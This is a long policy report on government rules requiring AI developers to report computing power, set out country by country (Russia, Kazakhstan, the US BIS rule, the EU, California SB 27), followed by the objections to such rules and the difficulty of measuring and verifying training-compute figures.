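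Such a figure appears only in the secondary rules, which the ministry put out for consultation on 27 November. According to Коммерсантъ's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* (2026), a developer seeking national or sovereign status for a model would send details of the computing infrastructure it used to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Each cluster would need a capacity of at least one exaflops (10^18 operations per second) for a national model and four for a sovereign model. The institute would also test the model, a government commission would decide on its status, and the ministry would enter it in a register. The rules are due to take effect on 1 March 2027.

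A developer would need 500 of Halden's chips for a national model and 2,000 for a sovereign one. These clusters are small by frontier developers' standards. The American order of 2023 required reports only from clusters at least 25 times the sovereign minimum. Running at 40% of its maximum speed, a four-exaflops cluster would take about 72 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

The Russian minimum also gives developers the opposite incentive from the American and European thresholds. A company that crosses 10^25 operations in Europe takes on duties, so it has a reason to report a low figure, while a Russian developer gains access to state support by reporting a high one. Коммерсантъ describes no fine for developers without a favourable assessment. They do not get the status, however, and could lose a good deal of business as a result, because the government can reserve some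 uses of AI for sovereign and national models.

The application has two weaknesses as a basis for planning. It covers infrastructure that the developer has already used, and the documents that Коммерсантъ lists do not include a forecast. Developers could tell the ministry which datasets they need and cannot find in the state catalogues, according to Prime's *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026). Prime describes no similar channel for computing power, but one could easily be added to the same form.

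The other weakness is that the applications would cover few developers. The ministry counts 1,490 developers that the rules might affect, based on a register of Russian software with AI features. The minister, Maksut Shadaev, expects at least two sovereign models and several national ones to be registered in spring 2027, as Tserkovny (2026) reports in *Шадаев: весной 2027 года в России зарегистрируют как минимум две суверенные модели ИИ*. The applications would therefore describe some of the country's largest clusters but include almost nothing about what everyone else uses or lacks.

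The dropped data centre benefits may return separately. In October a government working group drafted criteria for an official category of AI data centre, which Manukiyan (2026) sets out in *Правительство определило критерии для ИИ-дата-центров*. AI equipment would have to account for at least 30% of the site's IT electricity consumption, and the operator would meter it separately. Officials could then see how much of a mixed building's electricity went to AI, which the European reporting scheme does not show. The group also wants AI data centres to have their own code in Russia's classification of economic activities, which would make them easier to count. The criteria are still a draft and cover only present consumption. The government has not approved the support that qualifying centres would receive.

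### Kazakhstan: applications as a record of demand

Kazakhstan's law goes further than Russia's in having the state allocate computing power. President Tokayev signed it on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to EY. It creates a national AI platform where companies and public bodies can develop, train and try out models for a limited time.

Article 26 of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) governs access to the platform operator's computing resources. The ministry responsible for AI approves the access rules and decides which categories of users get priority. The operator must also take account of a government-approved list of priority economic sectors, which the ministry draws up with other ministries.

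The law does not require anyone to report computing power used or needed. Owners of AI systems must keep technical documentation with contents set by the ministry, and must take energy efficiency into account, but the law specifies no figures for either duty. The fines that EY lists are for failing to label AI-generated material and for mismanaging high-risk systems. They reach $1,700 for a large company that repeats an offence.

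Applications for access could still give the state a record of demand, but the law leaves their contents to the ministry. An application that named only the project and its sector would show only who wanted help. If applicants also had to state how many chips they wanted, for how long and from what date, the operator could add up the requests and compare them with the chips it had.

Suppose the operator has 1,000 chips for the next three months. Applicants in priority sectors ask for 900 and everyone else asks for 700. The operator gives the first group all 900 and divides the remaining 100 among the others. Its usage figures show 1,000 chips in use, while its applications show requests for 1,600. The ministry can see that the 600-chip shortage falls entirely outside the priority sectors. It might then buy more chips or reconsider its list of priority sectors.

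The figure of 1,600 could be too high, because applicants have little reason to limit their requests when the state bears the cost. It could also be too low, because a company outside the priority sectors may not apply if it expects a refusal, and a bank that runs 2,000 chips of its own doesn't appear in the operator's records. Keeping refused applications and asking successful applicants how much of their allocation they used would help correct for inflated requests, but neither step would account for the bank. Applications record demand for public machines at the price the state charges, which is enough for the operator to run its platform but not enough to calculate a national total.

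### Other national laws

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, a threshold set by decree. Developers of these systems must assess and reduce risks and send the results to the science ministry. The article concerns safety, and a developer can comply without forecasting its need for chips. Another article requires the government to promote AI data centres.

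In China, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 commits the state to advancing computing infrastructure for AI, but does not itself require companies to report. Ministry plans set the numerical targets, such as the October 2023 target of more than 300 exaflops nationwide by 2025. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, also includes computing capacity in the national AI infrastructure that the state is to develop.

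Any of these countries could still introduce reporting requirements that its statute does not mention. In Russia, the requirement to describe a cluster appeared in draft rules for applicants four months after the law, and a ministry elsewhere could similarly add a reporting form by decree.

| Law or rule | Status in December 2026 | Role of computing power | Present or past use reported | Future need reported |
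|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian draft law of March 2026 | Replaced by a shorter bill | State subsidises listed sites | No duty in KKMP's summary | No duty in KKMP's summary |
| Russian Law No. 243-FZ | In force, partly from March 2027 | None (threshold is in parameters) | No | No |
| Russian rules on model status | Draft, planned for March 2027 | Minimum for support, and report | By applicants | Not among the listed documents |
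| Kazakhstan's AI law | In force | State allots it | No | Only if the access rules require it |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 32 | In force | Threshold | No | No |

It is hard to say how common such provisions are worldwide. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026, leaving out the United States and China to focus on places without a frontier developer. They note that many governments care more about getting a share of AI's benefits, for example through access to computing power, than about its risks. But their mapping covers only risk, so it does not count laws on national capacity.

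Their results suggest that binding duties on developers are rare. Only 22% of the provisions they found are in binding law, and outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample requires developers to evaluate their models. Governments interested in the models themselves mostly build up their own ability to observe them.

Schwab and colleagues also lacked reported figures for training compute, so they had to rely on outside estimates to decide whether a country hosts a frontier developer. France and Canada were borderline cases, and stayed in the sample because the estimates for Mistral AI and Cohere fall below 10^26 operations. A government would have the same difficulty assessing its own companies unless it asked them for the figures.

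### Measuring capacity without a reporting duty

Governments can learn something about national capacity from public information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, did this in *Measuring Domestic Public Cloud Compute Availability for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), using what large cloud providers publish about where their data centres are and which AI chips customers can rent there. The method is cheap, works the same way across countries and does not burden companies. It can show that a country has no modern AI chips for rent, which helps a ministry decide whether to build a public cluster. But it does not show how many chips each location has or how busy they are, and it misses clusters that companies keep for themselves, as Halden does.

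The UK government's *Compute Roadmap* (2025) estimates that the country will need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030, about forty times the installed IT power demand of Halden's building. The government also plans to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers and small companies, twentyfold by the same year. It produced these figures without a law requiring AI companies to report their computing power, so planning evidently does not depend on such a law. However, company reports would be one way to check whether the estimate is accurate.

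A compulsory statistical survey is a middle option between these methods and a reporting duty in an AI law. Many countries already require businesses to answer official surveys, as Britain does under the Statistics of Trade Act of 1947. A statistics office could ask a sample of companies how many chip-hours they used last year, how many they expect to use in three years, and whether they were unable to get any they wanted. It would publish totals and keep individual answers confidential. The survey would cover the bank with its own chips, as well as companies that never apply for state support. It would not help a ministry choose between two applicants, because the ministry would not see their answers.

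### Choosing winners

That limitation appeals to anyone who worries about favouritism. A ministry that knows how much computing power each company has and plans to buy can steer cheap electricity, chips and contracts towards the companies it prefers. It can also tell which rivals a refusal would hurt most.

This objection has some force in Russia. The state would support only sovereign and national models, and CNews predicts in *Власти определились, какие ИИ-модели будут считать национальными* (2026) that many AI companies will not qualify. Proposed benefits include data centre rental on favourable terms, according to Bely (2026) in *Промпт перемен*, and tax deductions of up to 20 billion roubles per company, according to CNews's *Власти собираются ввести льготы для разработчиков ИИ* (2026). The state also owns a majority of Sberbank, whose GigaChat competes with Yandex's models. If both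 companies apply, a government commission will decide whether a state-controlled developer and its private rival qualify.

A minimum cluster size makes the problem worse, because it directs support to developers that already have access to plenty of chips. The draft refers to clusters a developer has used, so a small company might qualify by renting one, but it would have to pay for the rental before it could get support. The law firm Firm.One warns in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) that the cost of computing power, energy and equipment already keeps newcomers out of the market. It thinks the competition authority may come to regard large developers as dominant, especially those with state support and sectors reserved for their models. Reports on computing power could help the authority make that judgement, and so might be used against the companies the state favours.

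Supporters of reporting reply that without figures, a government spending public money will choose recipients by lobbying, reputation or order of application, which are hardly less open to favouritism. If it publishes its criteria and requires the same figures from every applicant, a rejected company can at least challenge the decision, and auditors can check whether the winners used what they received. Reporting need not be expensive. The Russian ministry estimates that its draft rules would cost developers 498 million roubles over six years, including testing and appeals, which would average about 330,000 roubles ($4,000) for each of the 1,490 developers.

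The reply is convincing for companies that ask the state for something. A government can fairly expect a developer that wants subsidised chips to say how many it has, how many it needs and what it did with the last ones. The reply is a much weaker reason to make every AI company report to the ministry that hands out the subsidies. A planner needs the other companies' figures only for the national total, which a statistics office could supply without telling the ministry what any one company has.

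## The case against compulsory reporting

Opponents object to compulsory reporting even where officials are impartial and have no chips or subsidies to hand out. They made many of their arguments in October 2024 comments on the rule BIS had proposed under the 2023 executive order. The trade associations mostly wanted fewer reports and better protection for the information in them. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule.

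### Cost to companies

BIS estimated in its Federal Register notice that the rule would take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, equal to two and a half full-time jobs. If 15 companies qualified, the most BIS expected, each would spend 333 hours a year, or about eight weeks of one person's time. BIS did not put a price on these hours. At an assumed $150 an hour for engineers and lawyers, they would cost $750,000 a year, or $50,000 per company.

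The trade associations think BIS underestimated the hours that reporting would take. CCIA (2024), which represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies, wrote that BIS's figure "vastly underestimates the time and resource intensity involved". SIIA (2024), whose members include nearly 400 software and information companies, agreed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that a company would need the people who run its chips and build and test its models, the business teams that forecast customers' computing needs, and lawyers for all of them. None of the three gave its own estimate.

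Even a large error would matter little to a frontier developer. Suppose one chip costs $2 an hour to run, and an invented company, Halden AI, uses 144 million chip-hours in a 60-day training run. The run would cost $288 million. The table compares the $50,000 cost of a report with the costs of this run and three smaller activities.

| Activity | Assumed cost | Report as a share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
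| Halden's run of 4 × 10^26 operations | $288 million | 0.02% |
| Smallest general run under the BIS rule, 10^26 operations | $69 million | 0.07% |
| Smallest biological run under the 2023 order, 10^23 operations | $69,000 | 72% |
| A year's electricity for a 500-kilowatt data centre at half load, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $220,000 | 23% |

If the report took ten times as long as BIS expected, it would still cost less than 1% of the smallest general run.

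Universities have more reason to worry about the reporting burden. The BIS definition of a "company" can include academic institutions and research centres. Few of them could pay for a run of 10^26 operations, but many could afford to train a biological model at the lower threshold. BIS planned a separate survey for those models and did not estimate how long it would take to complete. If that survey took as long as the main one, a laboratory could spend almost as much on the report as on the computing. A short form covering what the model does, who holds it and how much computing power it took would be more proportionate.

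BIS certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, which it counted as firms with at most $47 million in annual revenue. On the assumptions above, one qualifying run would cost such a firm more than a year's revenue. A start-up with little revenue but rich investors might be able to pay for a run, as SIIA feared, but it could then also afford to prepare the report.

Reporting rules are harder to apply to open-source projects. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) accepted that data on the AI industry would help the government, but warned of a disproportionate burden on projects without a conventional owner. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), an affiliated think tank, feared that central reporting would discourage people from contributing. Whoever owns or rents the chips for a run of this size could still report it. But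 asking who possesses a model's weights makes little sense once anyone can download them, so BIS could have dropped that question for models with published weights.

The data centre row in the table overstates the burden on operators. The European scheme mainly requires meter readings and equipment details, which take much less work to provide than test results and security plans. But cloud providers that have to report on their customers must first find out who those customers are. NetChoice (2024), another trade association, complained of "onerous requirements" in a separate Commerce Department proposal for these providers.

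CCIA and SIIA asked BIS to require reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber asked for annual reports. Either change would save time but give BIS less warning of training runs. If companies reported only on 15 April, covering their plans until 15 October, BIS might not hear of a December training run until the following April. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. For a run starting on 1 June, answers to questions sent on 15 April would then be due two weeks after training began. A better way to save time would be to require a full questionnaire once a year and a brief notice whenever a company commits to a large run, which is close to what the EU requires.

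Much of the expense probably comes from questions about testing and security. A company's infrastructure staff already know the capacity of its clusters, and the Chamber's own list includes teams that forecast computing needs. Simple capacity reports and demand forecasts should therefore be fairly cheap.

Monthly allocation reports would cost more. If each took as long as a quarterly BIS report, a company would spend 1,000 hours a year on them, or $150,000. California's SB 27 applies only to developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research, so they could easily pay this. The bill's cap on research computing could cost them far more than the paperwork.

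### Trade secrets

A rival that saw Halden's reports could learn when Halden's next large run was due and how much hardware Halden had. Thomas Kimbrell of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation warned that the BIS rule would put "sensitive proprietary information at risk". BIS agreed that the information was "extremely sensitive". CCIA and the Chamber wanted BIS to state that the reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records.

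Existing law provided much of this protection. The Defense Production Act restricts publication of the reports, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that another statute protects. An explicit exemption would mainly have removed doubt, and BIS could easily have added one.

It would not have limited how officials used the reports within government. OpenAI wanted BIS to use the information only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available, according to Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. Such a restriction would also address the fear that officials might use the figures to favour a competitor.

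Article 78 of the EU's AI Act places more duties on the officials who receive information. They must keep trade secrets confidential, and they must also request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

Publishing totals instead of individual figures protects companies only if there are enough of them. Nobody can pick out one operator in a national total for a hundred data centres. But if only Halden and one rival had large clusters and the government published a combined capacity of 3 × 10^20 operations per second, Halden could subtract its own 2 × 10^20 and work out the rival's exact capacity. Even with five companies, a total could reveal a lot to anyone who already had estimates for some of them.

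| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Main protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule | Never final | Publication only if the President finds secrecy contrary to the national defence | Few limits on use inside the government |
| EU AI Act | In force | Duties of secrecy, data minimisation and deletion | National authorities can hold copies as well as the AI Office |
| EU data centre reports | In force | Publication of totals and averages only | A total can expose an operator where there are very few |
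| California SB 27 | Introduced | Percentages reveal little about research methods | Competitors could see the monthly reports |

The objection is therefore much stronger against SB 27's public reports than against confidential ones.

### A central record that spies could steal

Rules that require officials to keep reports secret do not stop hackers. BIS wanted to know how each developer protected its models, and one break-in could have given a foreign intelligence service every company's answers.

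SIIA especially criticized the plan to file reports by email. If a company emails an encrypted file and sends the password in a second email, anyone who gets into the inbox has both. SIIA and CCIA wanted BIS to collect less data and provide a safer way to submit it, and SIIA suggested an isolated system with strict access controls.

Past break-ins justify the concern that hackers could get hold of the reports. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department would have received the reports. In January 2024, intruders broke into a system holding chemical plants' security plans at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which found no evidence that they had taken any data. SIIA had suggested another CISA portal as a possible model for the AI reports.

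No leak or misuse of a compute report appears to have become public, either from the BIS survey of January 2024 or from the European scheme. This is only mildly reassuring, because few companies have reported, the schemes are new, and a government might keep a theft secret.

Supporters can reply that spies already have good reason to attack the developers, which hold the same information as well as the models. Large clusters are also hard to hide. Neither point applies well to detailed security plans, but a regulator could reduce the risk of leaking them by inspecting them at the company and recording only its conclusions. It could also keep the compute figures in a separate system and round them, as the EU's Code of Practice already does for national authorities. Someone who stole the regulator's records would then learn roughly how large each company's training runs were, but not how to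 break in.

### Legal authority

BIS based its rule on section 705 of the Defense Production Act. *Letter for the Record AFPF on the Defense Production Act* (Schmidt and Kimbrell, 2024), which the Americans for Prosperity Foundation sent to a House subcommittee in March 2024, argued that the Act "lacks checks and balances and transparency requirements". The foundation's sister organisation, Americans for Prosperity, added that Congress in the 1950s had never envisioned the Act being used this way for an emerging technology in peacetime. In a statement published by Americans for Prosperity, Kimbrell said that "Emergency powers are meant to be temporary", but the BIS rule had no end date.

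These critics could point out that, according to Bullock, the government had mostly used section 705 for single surveys of an industry, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994. They could also cite President George H. W. Bush, who renewed the Act in 1992 but thought that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

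Bullock still thinks a legal challenge would have been weak. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act does not limit the government to one-off surveys. Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to cover homeland security, critical infrastructure, energy and space, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes only loosely connected with weapons. During the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, for example, the government used it to supply California with natural gas.

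In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on ambiguous laws, and that change would have helped a challenger. But section 705 expressly gives the President discretion to decide what information is "necessary or appropriate", so Bullock's reading seems better, although no court has ruled on it.

Any lawsuit would probably have had to come from a developer, and none seemed eager to sue. In its comment, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, longer deadlines, clearer definitions and secure handling. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed mandatory reporting in principle. Bullock predicted that the scheme would survive unless the next administration dropped it. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal the executive order as a hindrance to innovation, and President Trump did so.

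The objection about emergency powers applies only to schemes that rest on the Defense Production Act, which the European duties and SB 27 do not. A federal statute that specified the reports, their purpose and an expiry date would resolve most of the objection. Bullock also thinks that in an ideal world Congress would authorise the system explicitly.

### A first step towards licences or caps

Some opponents object mainly to what the reports might lead to. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation called the BIS rule a "dangerous precedent" that would expand government oversight. Bullock, who supports the rule, also links it to later regulation. He calls it an important first step in regulating frontier models because it would teach officials what to ask and how to interpret the answers.

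Recent bills make the fear more plausible. SB 27 would introduce reports together with a cap on research computing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious input to limit, and CAISI would need figures on its use to enforce a limit.

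However, reports don't give a government the power to issue licences or impose caps, and legislators can support reporting while voting against controls. The American experience suggests that licensing doesn't depend on compute reports either. The United States dropped its reporting scheme in January 2025, yet Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releasing models.

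Still, reports make controls easier to adopt, as both Bullock and the opponents recognise. A legislature that wants only information could forbid officials to use the reports to set limits, and let the reporting duty expire after a few years unless legislators vote to renew it. Opponents of SB 27 would be harder to reassure, because enforcing a cap is one of the main purposes of the bill's reports.

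David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now helps lead the President's science and technology council, would rely on product liability instead. In September he told AI companies to slow down voluntarily if they wished, and to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring them to tell the government their plans. But claims are usually brought after harm has occurred, while early-warning reports are meant to help officials act beforehand. A country can also have both, and the EU already requires training records and will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026.

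### Regulatory capture and the fight over state laws

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on 30 November 2026 for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could be used to help develop the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies wanted rules that would protect them from competition. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He argued that the plan would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for their own use.

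VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and modify. But the charge of regulatory capture is weak against compute reports. Sacks was attacking costlier duties such as audits, and a high compute threshold excludes most small custom models. SB 27's sponsors expect it to cover only five companies, so the reporting burden would fall on the leaders rather than their smaller rivals.

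Large companies could gain more from influencing the details of a law. CCIA and SIIA both urged BIS to measure computing power by a method proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. A common method is useful, but the companies that report should not be the only ones to design it. Large companies could also promote a weak law to prevent a stronger one. In October 2026, Hashim accused Anthropic of doing this with a draft bill circulated to lawmakers, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The leaked draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and he feared it would prevent tougher rules.

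Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, can have the same effect. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, was narrower because its three-year override would have covered state laws on developing AI models but not those on using them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft's sponsors spoke of "federalizing" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still have enforced the new federal standards. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group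 Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling.

The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Its requirements vary with a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had left committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In a letter to Senate leaders that month, a coalition of advocacy groups urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI, 2026).

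By December the main federal bills had moved towards the coalition's position. None of the three that Hashim and colleagues compare, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democrats' midterm victory could bring a federal standard but does not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

Differing state laws could make allocation reports expensive and confusing. If ten states copied SB 27 but defined research differently, Halden might have to tell one state that research took 60% of its computing power and another that it took 78%, and both figures would be correct. At 1,000 hours per state, the reports would cost Halden $1.5 million a year. A single federal form that states could also use would avoid most of this work without preventing states from adopting stricter safety rules.

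The three state frontier laws do not require AI developers to report compute, so pre-emption along the lines of the June draft would not remove any existing compute report from developers. It would matter more for future reports. It would threaten SB 27 and could stop New York's new office from adding a compute figure to its requirements. California's reporting rules on data centre electricity would probably survive, since they do not specifically regulate model development.

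## Whether reported figures can be measured and checked

The arguments for reporting assume that the figures are roughly right. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler write that training compute "can be verified by external actors", which they list as one of its advantages. Two honest companies that follow the same rules should report totals within a factor of two of each other for the same work. Officials could already catch a crude lie about rented chips. A company that hid a training run on its own chips would probably not be caught, because the methods that might expose it have worked only in simulations and limited experiments.

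### Two estimates of one training run

Developers estimate the total number of operations from the model's design or from the hardware, rather than counting them one by one. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines.

For an ordinary language model, the design method estimates the number of training operations by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model learns from. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Suppose Halden AI trains a model with 10^12 parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens. The estimate is 6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

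The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the training time in seconds, and the average utilisation (the share of that speed the chips actually reach). Halden uses 50,000 older chips, each with a maximum of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days at 40% utilisation. That gives about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, 14% less than the first estimate.

Real models can produce much larger gaps, for several reasons:

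- Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. If Halden's model used a tenth of them, the design method should give 1.8 × 10^25. Someone who entered the full parameter count would overstate the total tenfold.
- The design formula ignores the work of relating each token to the others in the same text, which becomes significant when texts are very long.
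- Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. This can add about a third to the hardware's work without changing the design estimate.
- "Utilisation" sometimes means the share of time that chips are busy. If Halden's chips were busy 60% of the time and an engineer used that figure, the estimate would rise to 2.3 × 10^26.
- Chips typically run about twice as fast in a number format with half as many digits, so an engineer who looks up the wrong maximum speed can double or halve the result.

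Outsiders also rarely know the utilisation. In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation for a small language model that used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, and calculates 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 35% utilisation, the total would be 4.6 × 10^23.

The Commission allows for these difficulties. Developers may use any method as long as they believe the true value is within 30% of the figure they report, and they should document their assumptions. Two companies that each used 2 × 10^26 operations could therefore report anything from 1.5 × 10^26 to 2.9 × 10^26 in good faith. The EU's Code of Practice calls for two significant figures, but the second means little with a margin this wide.

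An error of this size rarely changes whether a model is over a threshold, because most models fall well above or well below it. It matters near the threshold, where a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations under Europe's rules could have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the limit. Percentages in an allocation report should be less affected, since a wrong figure for the chips' speed inflates both the research figure and the total.

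### What the total includes

Disagreements over what to count can change a reported figure much more than arithmetic errors can. A finished model depends on much computing besides its main training run. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A separate "reward model" may score the attempts. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model.

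The table shows how much computing power Halden might have used for one model, in units of 10^25 operations. It compares the Commission's rules with the counting method in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which two trade associations recommended to BIS.

| Activity | Operations | Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 18 | Counts | Counts |
| Recalculating results to save memory | 6 | Leaves out | Leaves out |
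| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 4 | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private training data by machine | 3 | Counts | No specific rule |
| Training a reward model | 1 | Leaves out | Probably leaves out |
| An earlier run that Halden abandoned | 5 | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Training the teacher | 40 | Leaves out | Probably leaves out |
| Total | 77 | 25 | 22 or 25 |

The two sets of rules give nearly the same figure, and both count every operation equally, whatever the number format. Both figures are far from the 7.7 × 10^26 operations that Halden actually used. SB 27 would let each developer choose how to measure, so without further rules one developer might report the first figure in the column and another the last.

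The Commission generally counts all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and uses the best ten, the Commission counts the computing for all 100. It excludes computing that only taught people something, such as exploratory research, and computing for tests that do not improve the model. The Commission uses this full count to assess whether a model carries systemic risk. For other models, it counts only computing that directly adjusts the parameters.

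One exception looks easy to exploit. The Commission does not count the operations used to generate data that is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell machine-written text from other public text. Halden could therefore cut its total by 3 × 10^25 operations by publishing the data it had generated, though its rivals could then use the data too.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations, such as ignoring minor steps in the calculation, if together they change the total by less than 5%. This margin is narrower than the Commission's, but it applies to a different thing. The Forum also wants developers to report only the best variant of each underlying model every six months. That saves paperwork, but it would give a regulator an incomplete picture of a company that used a lot of computing power on several variants.

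The itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose would deal with disputes about what belongs in the total better than a single figure, because a regulator could add up the entries under its own rule, compare companies that had made different choices, and recalculate old totals if the rule changed.

Generating private training data can take a lot of computing. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, estimates that generating such data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about 25% as much computing as the model's initial training. Epoch describes phi-4 as an extreme case. Epoch's widely used estimates of training compute leave out this computing, so they could differ from a company's notice to the Commission even if both were accurate.

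### Legal ways to stay below a threshold

A company may be able to avoid a legal duty without lying. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold and proposes a remedy for each.

| Technique | How it avoids the threshold | Proposed remedy | EU position |
|---|---|---|---|
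| Fine-tuning | The developer gives a finished model a large amount of further training | Count fine-tuning above 15% of the original training compute | Counts it |
| Model reuse | The new model learns from an existing one | Assume a saving of up to ten times | Leaves out the teacher's training |
| Model expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | Adjust for a saving of 20% to 76% | Counts the training of the original weights |
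| More inference | The finished model does more computing for each answer | Take inference compute into account | Leaves it out |

The 15% figure comes from experiments on how language models improve with training. An extra 14.4% of training compute reduces a model's prediction error by about 2%, which is roughly the smallest improvement that the two authors can distinguish from chance. They want to ignore smaller additions of compute because so many people fine-tune models. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

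Suppose Halden trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with another 1.5 × 10^25. The fine-tuning is 17% of the original, so it counts, and the total of 1.05 × 10^26 exceeds a threshold of 10^26. If the fine-tuning took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or 13%, it would not count, and Halden would stay under the threshold even though the model had used 1.02 × 10^26 operations in all. California's SB 53 avoids this inconsistency by counting all fine-tuning.

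Distillation is harder to account for. A developer that uses its own larger model as the teacher can look up how much computing the teacher took, but one that uses a competitor's model usually cannot. Pistillo and Villalobos would in effect multiply the new model's training compute by up to ten, but their own examples show that this is a rough adjustment. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models needed 60% less computing than ordinary ones for the same performance, which would justify a multiplier of 2.5. Another model took a fiftieth of the computing used for its teacher. A simpler remedy would be to require developers to name any teacher model in their report and let officials decide whether the new model deserves attention.

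The two authors estimate that increasing inference compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 can typically replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. But a developer can raise the compute used per answer at any time after training, and customers often choose it. To use this trade-off to classify a model, a regulator would need regular reports on how the company ran it, which most laws do not require.

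### Records of chips and customers

Reporting rules are in effect voluntary if nobody checks the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways to monitor or control AI hardware and found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on companies' own figures and had no independent technical method of checking them.

The easiest check is to compare a reported total with the hardware behind it. If Halden rented the 50,000 chips in the earlier example for 90 days but reported only 9 × 10^24 operations, its cloud provider's bill would imply a utilisation of 2.3%. A company would be unlikely to knowingly pay for chips it used so little, so officials would have reason to question the reported total.

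Ansari considers cloud providers' records usable now, because providers already keep them for billing and for running their networks. But each provider has records only of its own customers. If Halden divided its work among five providers, someone would have to combine five sets of records. A company that owns its chips does not appear in any provider's records. The records also give only an upper limit on the computing power used, because a customer may have left some chips idle.

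Software can sometimes infer from a machine's activity whether it is training a model. One classifier described by Ansari identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, in a test where nobody was trying to fool it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a later experiment in which a classifier was right 98.2% of the time on ordinary workloads, but only 43% to 87% of the time on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. Such software could help a provider pick out customers to ask about, but its results would be weak evidence for a fine.

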